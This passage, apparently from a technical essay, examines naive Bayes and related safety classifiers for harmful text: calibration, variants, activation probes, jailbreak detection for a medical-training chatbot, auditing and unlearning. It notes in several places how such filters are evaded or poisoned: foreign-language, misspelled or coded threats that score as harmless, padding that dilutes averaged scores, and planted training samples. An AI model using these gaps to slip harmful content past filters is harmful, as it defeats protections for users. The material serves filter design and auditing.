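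A repeated word causes the same trouble as a pair of words. An author who has used a word once is likely to use it again, but the multinomial model treats each occurrence as independent evidence. Rennie and colleagues estimated the chance that a word of average frequency occurs nine times in one document. The model's figure was about 1 in 10²¹, while the true figure was about 1 in 20,000. In the toy corpus, a message that uses "detonate" three times gets 13.8 points for it, although the second and third occurrences may add little evidence.

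These errors accumulate with length. Kołcz and Yih (2007) explain in *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* that many weakly suggestive words can together make a classifier appear very confident, particularly in long documents. One of their remedies for spam filters is to average the words' log-odds instead of adding them, so that a document of ambiguous words can't get an extreme score. But in a safety filter, padding a threat with neutral words would lower its average, while an ordinary naive Bayes score would stay the same.

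### Why decisions and rankings often survive

A classifier can give poor probabilities and still make the right decisions. In an example adapted from Domingos and Pazzani, an item has a true probability of 0.51 of being harmful. If the model estimates 0.99, the estimate is badly wrong, but a filter that flags items above 0.5 still correctly flags this one, since it is more likely harmful than not.

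They show how much double counting such a filter can tolerate in a case with three features, A, B and C. The two classes are equally common, and B is a copy of A, so the model counts A twice. Let p be the probability of harm given A alone, and q the probability given C alone. The correct rule is to flag an item if

q > 1 − p

but naive Bayes flags it if

q > (1 − p)² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.35, the correct decision is to let the item pass, because C is stronger evidence than A. Counting A twice makes the model flag the item. The two rules disagree only when A and C are evidence for opposite decisions and C is somewhat stronger than A. This happens in about 10% of all combinations of p and q, but how often it happens in practice depends on the data.

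Domingos and Pazzani also compared naive Bayes with three other learning methods on 28 data sets, many of them medical. It was more accurate than C4.5, a leading decision-tree program, on 19 of them and less accurate on 9. The degree of dependence between pairs of features explained at most 4% of the variation in its advantage over any of the three. So strong dependence does not by itself mean naive Bayes will do badly. But the other three methods date from the 1990s, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well naive Bayes would do against a neural classifier on text.

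Their argument also assumes that the filter flags at even odds and that both kinds of error are equally bad. Operators of safety filters often choose a much higher or lower threshold. They depend on how the scores rank the texts, because a threshold can separate harmful from harmless texts only if most harmful ones score higher.

Rankings are fairly robust too. Zhang and Su (2004), in *Naive Bayesian Classifiers for Ranking*, note that if two items have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, estimates of 0.5 and 0.45 still rank them correctly. They measured ranking quality by the probability that a randomly chosen positive item ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Across 15 data sets, this averaged 90.4% for naive Bayes and 85.3% for a decision-tree method designed for ranking.

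One of their examples shows that a classifier can rank items perfectly and still misclassify some. Suppose an item is harmful if it has at least 8 of 25 warning signs. Domingos and Pazzani had proved that naive Bayes, trained on every possible combination of signs, wrongly flags items with 6 or 7. Zhang and Su proved that it still ranks every harmful item above every harmless one. Only the threshold is wrong, so changing one constant corrects the errors.

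Double counting doesn't change the ranking if it affects all the evidence equally. If every word were counted twice, the weights in every text would add up to twice the correct total, and the order would stay the same. The ranking can go wrong when one class has more linked words than the other. In the San Francisco example, the document with five mentions of Boston and three of San Francisco ranks as more typical of San Francisco than a document that mentions Boston once and San Francisco never. The first document has stronger evidence for Boston, and no threshold can correct the order. Something similar could happen in a safety filter if many harmful examples were copies of one template. The template's words would always occur together, and the filter would add all their weights to the score of a news article that quoted it.

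### Repairing the probabilities with a calibration curve

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 90% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are in fact harmful. A developer can check this with labeled texts that played no part in training. The simplest method, which Zhang and Su credit to Zadrozny and Elkan, is a histogram: divide the scores into ranges and count how many texts in each range are harmful. For 1,000 new messages, the result might look like this:

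| Score | Model's probability | Messages | Threats | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | below 0.12 | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| −2 to 2 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 to 6 | 0.88 to 0.998 | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Above 6 | above 0.998 | 40 | 36 | 90% |

The filter then reports the observed share instead of the model's probability. The message with "detonate", "fuse" and "school", which scored 7.71, gets 90% instead of 99.96%. Texts in a higher score range still get a higher probability, but all texts in the same range now get the same one.

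The correction also lets the score be read as evidence again. According to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025), a model's log-ratio can be called a "weight of evidence" only if the model is e^w times as likely to produce the value w under one hypothesis as under the other. The weights in the message with "fuse" add up to 9.91. But 36 of the 100 threats and 4 of the 900 harmless messages scored above 6. A threat was therefore 81 times as likely as a harmless message to score above 6, so a score in that range is worth only log 81, or 4.39.

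An auditor can inspect this repair as easily as the rest of the model, since it consists of four more ratios of counts. However, the entries in the ledger no longer add up to the final probability. A developer who wants them to can instead fit a straight line, which multiplies every score by one number and adds another. If the multiplier is 0.5, every weight in the ledger is halved and the sum still works. Finding the best line requires iterative training, but of only two numbers.

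Neither method removes the double counting from an individual text. Two messages may both score 7.71, one because of linked words and the other because of several unrelated signs of a threat. The curve gives both a 90% probability of being a threat, which is right on average but too high for the first. The curve also depends on enough labeled threats. With only 40 messages in the top range, the true share of threats could easily be 80% or 97%. The curve also shifts if threats become rarer.

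### What a weight leaves out

A weight shows how often a term occurred under each label, but not why. "School" has a positive weight in the toy corpus, perhaps because people threaten schools, or perhaps because the developers collected many of the threats from a forum for students. In the second case, the weight will skew the filter's scores on messages from anywhere else. The weight also does not show whether somebody labeled a message as a threat because of a real danger, a cautious policy or fatigue, since all of these enter the counts in the same way.

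A weight also doesn't show how much data it is based on. "Detonate" has a weight of 4.61, but it occurs so rarely in the data that adding a single harmless occurrence would reduce the weight to 3.91. Another word could have the same weight after thousands of occurrences, and one more would hardly change it. Reviewers should therefore see the counts next to the weights.

A word has the same weight in every sentence. The scores of "I will detonate it" and "I will not detonate it" differ only by the weight of "not", which the model adds regardless of what the word negates. "The student threatened the teacher" and "the teacher threatened the student" have the same score. A word with two meanings, such as "shoot" for a photographer and a gunman, has one weight that averages over both.

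Counting word pairs as terms captures some context, since "not detonate" can then have its own weight. But it also increases double counting, because each pair overlaps with the single words in it. A model that counts "San", "Francisco" and "San Francisco" adds three weights for one city name.

### Texts made of unseen words

Words that were not in the training set have no weights, so a message made up entirely of them gets only the prior, the first line of the ledger, as its score. In the toy corpus, that score is −2.20, a probability of 0.10, whatever the message means. A threat written in another language, in deliberate misspellings or in a simple code could get this score.

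A reader can't tell from the score that anything is wrong. A message with "detonate" once, "school" twice and "homework" twice also gets exactly 0.10, because the ratios multiply to 1. A person would be unsure about both messages for different reasons, since this one has strong evidence on both sides that happens to cancel, while the unreadable one has no evidence at all.

Calibration can make this worse. In the example above, a score of −2.20 falls into the lowest range, where only 1% of messages were threats. Most messages in that range were ordinary ones full of harmless words, but calibration gives the unreadable message the same 1% probability of being a threat.

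If a program applies the smoothing formula to unseen words instead of skipping them, each one counts toward a threat, because the developers had less threatening text than harmless text. Each has a ratio of about 10,000 ÷ 2,000, or 5, and a weight of 1.61. Ten such words would put the odds of a threat at about a million to one. An auditor should find out which rule a filter uses, since skipping unseen words lets nearly all unfamiliar text pass, while smoothing them flags it.

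A better arrangement is to skip unseen words but report the share of the text they make up. The operator can then send texts with few known words to a person or another classifier. An auditor can check this share by counting. It will not catch a text whose words are all familiar but have taken on new meanings, a weakness that shows up when classifiers are used on texts from new sources.

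## Variants that keep the counting or the one-step training

Naive Bayes double-counts evidence from correlated words, ignores most word order and estimates poorly when a class has little text. Researchers have changed the formula to reduce each of these faults. Most of the changes keep training by formula but make the weights harder to read, while a few give up training by formula but keep the weights readable.

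### Complement naive Bayes and adjusted counts

Some filters sort texts into several categories, such as weapons, fraud and harmless, but have few examples of some of them. Rennie and colleagues use two coins to show how uneven data distort the result. The first coin has a 25% chance of landing heads and the second has a 20% chance. Someone tosses the first coin once and the second twice, then attributes a new head to the coin with the higher observed share of heads. This method picks the second coin 27% of the time and the first 24% of the time, with ties in the remaining cases, even though the first coin is more likely to land heads.

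Complement naive Bayes evens out the amount of data by estimating each category c from all the texts outside it:

p(t | not c) = (n(t, not c) + α) ÷ (n(not c) + αV)

The score of category c is log p(c) minus the sum of log p(t | not c) over the terms in the text. A text therefore goes to the category whose complement fits it worst, apart from the effect of p(c). Training is still a single pass of counting. But the term probabilities for the weapons category now describe texts that are not about weapons, so to see how strongly "detonate" suggests weapons, a reviewer has to compare the word's probabilities across the categories.

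With only two classes the change has no effect. The texts outside the harmful class are simply the harmless ones, so subtracting the harmless score from the harmful score gives

log(prior odds) − Σ log p(t | harmless) + Σ log p(t | harmful)

which is the ordinary naive Bayes score. A filter that only separates harmful from harmless texts gains nothing from complement counts, however few harmful examples it has.

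Rennie and colleagues made other changes that do affect two-class filters. To keep a class with many linked words from dominating, they divide each class's log-probabilities by the sum of their absolute values. The differences between the classes are then no longer logarithms of probability ratios, so a reviewer can't conclude that a weight of 0.69 doubles the odds. They also adjust the counts before training. If a word occurs n times in a text, they enter log(1 + n). With base-2 logarithms, three occurrences count as two, and nine as about 3.3. They also give less weight to words that occur in many texts and scale down the counts from long texts. The scaling for length helped most. A program can recompute these numbers, but a person can no longer verify one by searching the examples for a word and counting the hits.

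Together, the changes raised accuracy on a collection of company web pages from 58% to 92%, although plain naive Bayes reached about 85% with a well-chosen smoothing constant.

A simpler remedy for repeated words is to count each word at most once per text, in both training and scoring. Wang and Manning found this about one percentage point more accurate than using full counts, with a negligible difference on very short texts (*Baselines and Bigrams*, 2012). The model is also easier to check, because each count is the number of texts that contain the word. Unlike the Bernoulli model, this variant ignores absent words.

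### Word and character sequences as terms

Counting word pairs changes the vocabulary and leaves the formula alone. Wang and Manning give "killing cancer" as an example of a phrase that is positive although its words are negative. They measured the accuracy of naive Bayes with and without pairs on several tasks:

| Task | Single words | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable or unfavorable, full-length film reviews | 83.6% | 86.6% |
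| Favorable or unfavorable, one-sentence reviews | 77.9% | 79.0% |
| Newsgroups on atheism or religion | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| Newsgroups on baseball or cryptography | 99.3% | 99.4% |

Word pairs helped more in classifying opinions than topics, probably because a single keyword is often enough to identify a topic. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones partly in topic and partly in the writer's intent, so the gain for a safety filter could fall anywhere between the two. Adding three-word sequences made the results slightly worse.

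Word pairs are often easier to interpret than single words, but there are far more of them. The toy vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million ordered pairs. Most would never occur in the training set, and many of the others would occur only once, so the smoothing constant would largely determine their weights.

Counting character sequences helps with misspellings. "Detonate" contains six three-letter sequences: "det", "eto", "ton", "ona", "nat" and "ate". The disguised spelling "det0nate" still contains three of them, so a model that counts such sequences has some evidence where a word-based model has none. The weights are much harder to interpret, though. The weight of "ate" averages over "detonate", "chocolate" and "private", so a reviewer can hardly judge whether it is reasonable. Double counting also gets worse, since "detonate" alone now adds six overlapping entries to the score.

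### Averaged one-dependence estimators

Another approach is to weaken the independence assumption itself. A one-dependence estimator picks one feature of the text as a "parent" and assumes that the others are independent given the class and that parent. Webb, Boughton and Wang (2005), in *Not So Naive Bayes*, avoid having to choose the parent by averaging over all of them. For each class c they compute

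Σᵢ p(c, xᵢ) × Πⱼ p(xⱼ | c, xᵢ)

where each x is a feature, such as the presence or absence of a term. The sum includes only parents that occur in at least 30 training examples. If there are none, the method falls back on naive Bayes. Training consists of counting how often each pair of features occurs together in each class, and a new example only adds to those counts.

Averaging the estimators reduces double counting. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has only three terms, "detonate", "fuse" and "school". The first two always occur together, in 19% of threats and 0.1% of harmless messages, and "school" is independent of them. For a message with all three terms, naive Bayes multiplies the odds of a threat by 190 twice instead of once, so the odds are 190 times too high. When "detonate" or "fuse" is the parent, the other has a probability of 1 in both classes and adds nothing.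 Only the estimator with "school" as the parent counts the evidence twice, and it contributes little to the sum because it multiplies two small probabilities. The averaged odds are therefore only about 9% too high.

Webb and colleagues tested the averaged method on 37 data sets. Its error rate was lower than that of naive Bayes on 22 and higher on 8, and its average error was 20.4%, compared with 21.9% for naive Bayes. None of the data sets was a collection of texts, and none had more than 61 attributes. Table size is a serious obstacle for text because it grows with the square of the vocabulary. With two classes and 1,000 terms, each present or absent, naive Bayes needs 4,000 entries and the averaged method needs 8 million. With 100,000 terms, the averaged method would need 80 billion.

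The ledger also becomes more complicated, because the final score is the logarithm of a sum of products, which does not split into one weight per term. A reviewer would get a separate ledger for each parent in the message and would have to combine them to see what any one word contributed.

### Fitting a few numbers, or all of them

Developers can keep the counted weights and fit only a few other numbers by iterative training, such as how much each part of a text matters. Raina, Shen and colleagues, in *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, did this for newsgroup messages, where the body has many more words than the subject line and so dominates an ordinary naive Bayes score. Their score is

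θ₀ + θ₁b₁ + θ₂b₂

where b₁ is the average weight of the words in the subject line and b₂ the average in the body. Only the multipliers θ₁ and θ₂ and the constant θ₀, which takes the place of the log prior odds, come from iterative training. To avoid fitting them to texts that had already influenced the counts, Raina and colleagues subtract each text's own counts before scoring it. The method almost always made fewer errors than naive Bayes, especially with little training data.

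A safety filter could separate a user's question from an attached file in the same way. The word weights would remain ratios of counts, and a reviewer would have only three fitted numbers to understand. But because b₁ and b₂ are averages, padding would dilute the evidence of a threat, as in Kołcz and Yih's spam filter.

Wang and Manning go further and fit a multiplier for every term. They start from the naive Bayes weight r(t) of each term, which they call the log-count ratio, and compute

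score = b + Σ w(t) r(t)

over the distinct terms in the text. The multipliers w(t) and the constant b come from a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with as wide a margin as possible between the classes. Wang and Manning report that logistic regression gives similar results. They then pull the multipliers toward their average size, w̄:

w′(t) = (1 − β) w̄ + β w(t)

If β is 0, every term has the same multiplier, so the term weights are the naive Bayes weights rescaled. If β is 1, the fitted multipliers apply in full. Wang and Manning used 0.25. With word pairs included, accuracy on full-length film reviews was 86.6% for naive Bayes, 89.2% for a support vector machine on plain word features and 91.2% for the combination. On one-sentence reviews, accuracy was 79.0%, 77.7% and 79.4%, so fitting hardly helped there.

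Fitting the terms jointly reduces double counting. If "detonate" and "fuse" always occur together, they get equal multipliers that split the evidence between them. The score is still a sum with one entry per term, so the ledger can still list each term's contribution. But an entry no longer shows how much more common a word is in harmful texts, because it also depends on all the other words in the vocabulary. A word that is more common in harmful texts can even count as evidence against harm.

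This variant is no longer trained in closed form, so an auditor can't check the entry for "detonate" from that word's counts and has to repeat the whole fit. The repeated fit should give the same result as the original, as with regularized logistic regression.

### Language models trained on harmful text

Counting can also produce a simple language model. An n-gram model estimates the probability of each word from the few words before it, using counts of short sequences. Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, trained such a model only on web pages labeled as adult content, then measured how well it predicted other pages. Their measure was perplexity:

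perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ m) Σ log p(tᵢ | preceding words))

where m is the number of words. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the words an average probability of one in ten, using the geometric mean. The filter flags a page if its perplexity is below a threshold, since the page then resembles the adult pages. Training is in closed form. The smoothing method, called modified Kneser-Ney, takes a little probability from sequences in the data and passes it to others according to a formula.

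The model uses context, which naive Bayes mostly ignores, but it has no harmless class to compare with. A common phrase such as "terms and conditions" is easy to predict in any text, so it lowers the perplexity of a harmless page too. A reviewer can list the probability of each word, but a high probability may mean only that the word is common.

With 23,702 training pages and a threshold of 13.51, the filter reached an average F1 of 99% over the two classes in its test. But on another file of 119,280 web pages, it caught only 4 of the 31 labeled as adult. It also flagged 1,225 pages without that label, and the labels don't show how many of those were adult content. In a file that had supplied training pages, it caught all 28 pages labeled as adult.

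Jansen and colleagues suggest that adult content differs between files and that their training pages came from only some of them. The model may also have memorized its training pages, since a perplexity of 13.51 is very low for unfamiliar web text. The test was also easy because its adult examples came from a web crawl and its harmless ones from sources such as Wikipedia and emails, so a filter could do well by recognizing the source. A FastText classifier trained on a similar mixture scored 91% in testing but flagged 65% of a sample of ordinary web pages.

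### A closed-form classifier on a model's activations

The methods so far use words or characters as features. A classifier can instead replace word counts with activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural language model produces for every token (a word or part of one) as the model processes a prompt. These numbers reflect the token's context.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested this on 12 small language models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The method has four steps:

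1. Run 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts through the language model.
2. At one layer, take the largest value of each activation across the tokens of a prompt. This gives one list of 896 to 2,048 numbers per prompt, depending on the model.
3. Average the lists for the harmful prompts and for the harmless ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1.
4. To score a new prompt, multiply each of its numbers by the corresponding number in that result and add up the products.

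The result of step 3 is a direction in the space of activations. It comes straight from a formula:

w = (μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)) ÷ ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖

where each μ is an average list. It is the direction of a linear discriminant, a classic statistical classifier, if all the numbers vary equally and without correlation within each class. This resembles the independence assumption of naive Bayes. In fact, a naive Bayes model that describes every number by a bell curve of the same width gives the same direction.

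For comparison, Llorente-Saguer also improved the direction with up to 300 steps of iterative training. The main measure was AUROC, which Zhang and Su also used. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

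| Direction | Average AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Iterative training | 0.982 | 79.7% |

The AUROC values are nearly equal, but the closed-form direction misses 29.4% of harmful prompts, about 45% more than the 20.3% missed by the other direction. The gap varied by model. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2, both directions caught 85.7%, but on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, the closed-form direction caught 65.4% and the other caught 83.4%. These recall figures are uncertain because a 1% false positive rate allows only seven or eight wrong flags among the 750 harmless test prompts. On the same test, the dedicated safety classifier WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, caught 99.6%, but ShieldGemma, with 9 billion, caught only 30.4%.

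The one-step formula covers only the last part of the system. The language model itself was trained iteratively on a vast amount of text. Llorente-Saguer also had to choose the layer, by computing a direction for each layer and keeping the direction that worked best on another 100 prompts. Anyone with the same language model, prompts and extraction rules should get the same direction, apart from rounding.

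People can't interpret the direction, however, because its entries refer to numbered activations that have no names or agreed meanings. The direction also depends on how the activations are extracted. Using the last token instead of the maximum over tokens gave a direction about 73 degrees away from the first. Both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts well, so neither can be the only representation of harm in the model.

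All the harmful training prompts originally ended with a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did, so a classifier that looked only at the final punctuation mark would have had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer noticed this and removed the marks. In a naive Bayes model with "full stop at the end" as a term, the mistake would have appeared near the top of the list of weights, whereas nobody could have seen it in a list of 896 unnamed numbers. The tests used only single prompts in clean English, without deliberate attempts at evasion.

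### Features with names

A language model can also supply features that people understand. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied a platform where medical students practice on simulated patients. A jailbreak usually means a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, but here it includes any message that derails the exercise or breaks professional standards. Six people rated 2,302 messages for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behavior and distraction from the task. The team trained small BERT-family neural networks to predict these ratings, then used the four predictions as inputs to seven simple classifiers.

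One of these was Gaussian naive Bayes, which replaces term probabilities with a bell curve for each feature and class. The mean and variance of each curve come directly from the training data. The test set held 281 messages from 11 conversations that the team had kept out of training:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
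| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| XGBoost | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| LightGBM | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Decision tree | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The figures imply that 61 of the messages were jailbreaks. Naive Bayes caught 51 of them with 19 wrong flags, and the random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught 50 with 17. The random forest therefore made one more correct decision out of 281, so the choice between them hardly matters here. The quality of the ratings matters more, since the F1 of naive Bayes rose from 0.78 to 0.86 when it used human ratings instead of predicted ones. The networks' predictions accounted for only 50% to 61% of the variation in the human ratings.

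Some errors came from information that the four features don't capture. Most of the classifiers missed "Listen to his forehead", which is polite and sounds medical but makes no clinical sense. They also missed students' polite requests for the answer to the case. They flagged some harmless messages, including "Good for you", which has no medical content.

A reviewer can easily follow the last step of this system, because it combines four named ratings. The reviewer cannot see why a network gave a message a low rating for professionalism, but can rate the same message and compare the results, which is impossible for an unnamed activation. The filter's features can therefore be checked, even though its networks needed iterative training.

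### One-step training and readability are separate

How readable a model is depends on what its parameters refer to, not on whether it was trained in one step. Suppose a developer replaced every word in the toy corpus with a random number and threw away the key. Counting would produce the same weights, and the same decisions on texts coded the same way, but nobody could judge whether term 407 should have a weight of 4.61. The activation classifier's weights are just as hard to judge, because there was never a key to what they refer to.

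A developer could also find the parameters of naive Bayes by iterative training, raising the likelihood in small steps until it stopped improving. This would produce the same readable list that counting gives in one pass. Wang and Manning's classifier needs iterative training and still produces a list of words with one number each, although those numbers are harder to interpret than ratios of counts.

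When a developer says that a filter "trains in one step", an auditor learns something about how easy the training is to repeat, but not whether anyone can understand the resulting filter.

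## What an auditor can recompute, trace and remove

Training a naive Bayes filter produces two tables of counts, one for harmful texts and one for harmless texts. An auditor who has these tables and the training data can recount the data, trace a weight to particular documents, delete a document, calculate how far bad records could move a weight, and combine tables from several organizations. Logistic regression and neural networks allow some of this, but usually with more work or less certainty.

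### Recounting the data

To repeat the count, the auditor needs the labeled texts, the developer's tables and the exact counting rules, including the vocabulary and the program that splits text into words. The auditor then compares the new tables with the developer's cell by cell. The toy corpus produces 1,000 term counts and one text count for each of the two classes, and all 2,002 numbers should match exactly. If the developer's table lists 19 occurrences of "detonate" in threatening messages and the auditor finds 18, the auditor knows which word and which class to investigate.

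An auditor can reasonably expect an exact match because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. The auditor can read the texts in a different sequence, split them among fifty machines or use another type of chip. Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every step, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that kept three digits and added 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right would round 100.4 to 100 twice and end with 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round that to 101. Chips that add long lists in parallel group the numbers differently, so their totals can differ too.

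Karim (2026) used this property of whole numbers in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* to run a language model with identical output on two types of processor. Karim warns that, besides avoiding fractions, a program must fix the size of its numbers and what happens when one gets too large. A four-byte counter, for example, can't go above about 4.3 billion, and a common word could appear more often than that in a large collection of web pages.

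Comparing counts is safer than comparing weights, because weights are logarithms and different machines may round their last digits differently. If the developer stores each weight as a whole number of thousandths, the scores will also be the same on every machine.

A match also rules out influence from undisclosed texts, since their words would have changed the counts. The developer could have used different texts with the same totals, but the model would then be the same. The main obstacle is access, because examples for a filter on weapons research may be too dangerous to share. Adjusted counts such as log(1 + n) also bring fractions back, so an exact comparison requires adding them in a fixed order.

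With regularized logistic regression, the auditor has to refit the model, and the new weights will match the original ones only approximately. The auditor must decide how large a difference to accept, and a few undisclosed training texts might change the weights by less than that.

### Repeating the training of a neural network

In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues distinguish between determinism and reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, while a reproducible one gives the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. Many machine-learning programs have a deterministic mode, but an auditor with another type of chip needs reproducibility.

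In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained networks on three types of graphics processor (GPU). The results differed even with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so small rounding differences can grow. Networks trained this way can have similar accuracy but classify individual items differently.

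Fixing the seed may remove little of the variation, even on the same type of chip. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained image classifiers repeatedly on GPUs and found that the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.027 with different seeds and 0.02 with fixed ones. A mismatch in an audit therefore doesn't prove that a developer cheated, and a dishonest developer could blame the mismatch on this variation. According to Donaghy and colleagues, a few training examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

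Neural training can be made reproducible. In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer computes with extra digits, rounds at intervals and records which way the borderline cases were rounded, so that the auditor can round them the same way. This gave identical results across the three GPU types for an image network with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. If the auditor's result differs from the trainer's, the two compare saved versions of the model until they find the step where the results diverged. A judge then only has to examine that part of the training.

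When Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, they fixed the order of every sum and made each random number depend only on the seed and its position. Anyone can therefore replay a single training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with a published hash, a short fingerprint of the model at that step. Replaying the whole run would take too much computation for one such machine, so many auditors have to share the work. Training ran about five times slower than with standard software.

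Training can therefore be reproduced exactly even when it isn't done by counting. Fine-tuning a safety classifier takes far less computing than training a language model from scratch, so a developer could probably accept the slowdown. But the audit would cover only the fine-tuning, unless somebody had also trained the underlying language model reproducibly.

With a cryptographic proof of correct training, an auditor would not have to repeat the training. Srivastava and colleagues report that such proofs have been practical only for simple models such as logistic regression. For one image network, a proof system took 22 minutes to process a single batch of 16 training inputs.

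### Tracing a weight to its documents

Every count in naive Bayes is a sum over documents, so an auditor can list the documents behind any weight. If the training data records each text's source, such as its author or website, the auditor can also group the texts containing a term by source and calculate the largest source's share of the count. If that share is high, the auditor recomputes the weight without that source.

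Suppose that 30 of the 39 occurrences of "school" in threats came from one student forum, in 30 messages of ten words each. Without those messages, the ratio is (10 ÷ 1,700) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000), or 0.59, and the weight falls from 0.69 to −0.53, so "school" would count as evidence against a threat. If a single author had written 15 ten-word threats containing "detonate", removing them would lower that word's weight from 4.61 to 3.30, and it would still be strong evidence of a threat.

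*Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) found that in a widely used collection of hate speech on Twitter, one user wrote 1,927 of the tweets labeled racist, and two others wrote 1,320 and 964 of those labeled sexist. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) reports that two users produced 65% of all the hate speech in the collection, and that "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with hate speech. The measure of association was the logarithm of the ratio between a word's frequency in hateful tweets and its frequency in all tweets, which is close to a naive Bayes weight. An auditor who noticed "football" near the top of a list of weights could look up the tweets containing it and see whether they came from a few authors or a single argument.

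A test on the same collection could easily miss the problem, because those two users' tweets were in both the training and test sets. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) found in *Detection of Abusive Language* that abusive-language classifiers score much lower in realistic settings with less of this kind of bias.

A trace is only as reliable as the record of sources. One person can post from many accounts, and many people can copy the same template. A high share from one source isn't always a fault, since a single police archive might hold most of the known examples of a rare kind of threat.

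Logistic regression allows a partial trace. With a penalty on squared weights, setting the derivative to zero gives

w(t) = (1 ÷ k) × Σ (y − p) n(t)

where the sum runs over the training documents, y is a document's correct label, p is the model's predicted probability, n(t) is the number of times the term occurs in the document and k is the strength of the penalty. An auditor can list each document's contribution, but p depends on all the other weights. To see how the model would look without one source, the auditor has to refit it. A neural network has no word weights to trace.

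### Deleting a document by subtraction

A developer may have to remove a text after training because its author withdraws consent, its label was wrong or an attacker planted it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of removal methods, calls removal exact if the resulting model is indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the text.

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) shows that subtraction can remove a training text exactly from a naive Bayes classifier. Given the text and its label, the program subtracts 1 from the number of texts in that class, subtracts the text's words from the class's term counts and applies the naive Bayes formula to the new counts. These counts are the same as if the text had never been included, so the classifier is identical to one retrained without it.

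In the toy corpus, deleting a ten-word threat that contains "detonate" once leaves 18 occurrences of that word among 990 words. Its smoothed probability changes from 20 ÷ 2,000 to 19 ÷ 1,990, and its weight falls from 4.61 to 4.56. The weights of words not in the message rise by 0.005, because the threatening class now has fewer words in total.

Cao and Yang tested removal by subtraction on a reimplementation of Zozzle, a naive Bayes detector of malicious JavaScript. Retraining without one planted sample took more than a day, while subtracting its counts took less than a second. They had to change only 21 lines of code.

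The deleted text may also have influenced the choice of vocabulary. Zozzle selects its features with a statistical test based on four counts, which are the numbers of malicious and harmless programs that contain the feature and the numbers that don't. To delete text, the developer has to update these counts and repeat the selection, which requires keeping counts for the rejected features too. In Cao and Yang's experiments, only a couple of features changed. *An Investigation on Learning, Polluting, and Unlearning the Spam Emails* (2021) used the same two stages on a spam filter, which then performed exactly like one trained without the planted emails.

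Subtracting a text's counts doesn't remove other copies or quotations of the text, and it doesn't change any smoothing constant or threshold that the developer chose while the text was still in the data. It can also reveal the deleted text's words, though not their order, to anyone who has the tables from before and after the deletion and subtracts one from the other. A developer who deletes texts for privacy should therefore withhold the old tables, or at least delete many texts at once.

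Logistic regression has no such shortcut, but the developer can resume training from the old weights. Cao and Yang did this with PJScan, a detector of malicious PDF files that uses a support vector machine. Resuming took 2.4 rounds of adjustment on average, compared with 42 for retraining from scratch. If a model has only one optimum, as regularized logistic regression does, both methods converge to the same weights.

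The result of training a neural network depends on its starting point, so the general way to remove a deleted item's influence is to train again without it. Developers can reduce the work by splitting the data into parts, training a separate network on each, and retraining only the network whose part contained the item. Each network then learns from less data.

*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to delete training items by subtraction when a model uses neural features. A fixed neural network converts each item into a list of numbers, and fixed rules sort similar items into bins. Each bin holds counts and sums that correct the predictions of a simple base model, so the program can delete an item by subtracting it from its bins. The base model learns from a small random sample, 0.5% of the data in the main tests, and deleting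 an item from this sample requires a full rebuild.

One version removes only an item's label. Its accuracy was within two percentage points of the split-data method on 11 of 15 data sets. Another version removes the whole item, which lowers accuracy further. Neither changes the fixed network, which keeps whatever it learned in its own training. The bins also have no names, so a model that allows exact deletion can still be unreadable.

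### Limiting the damage from bad records

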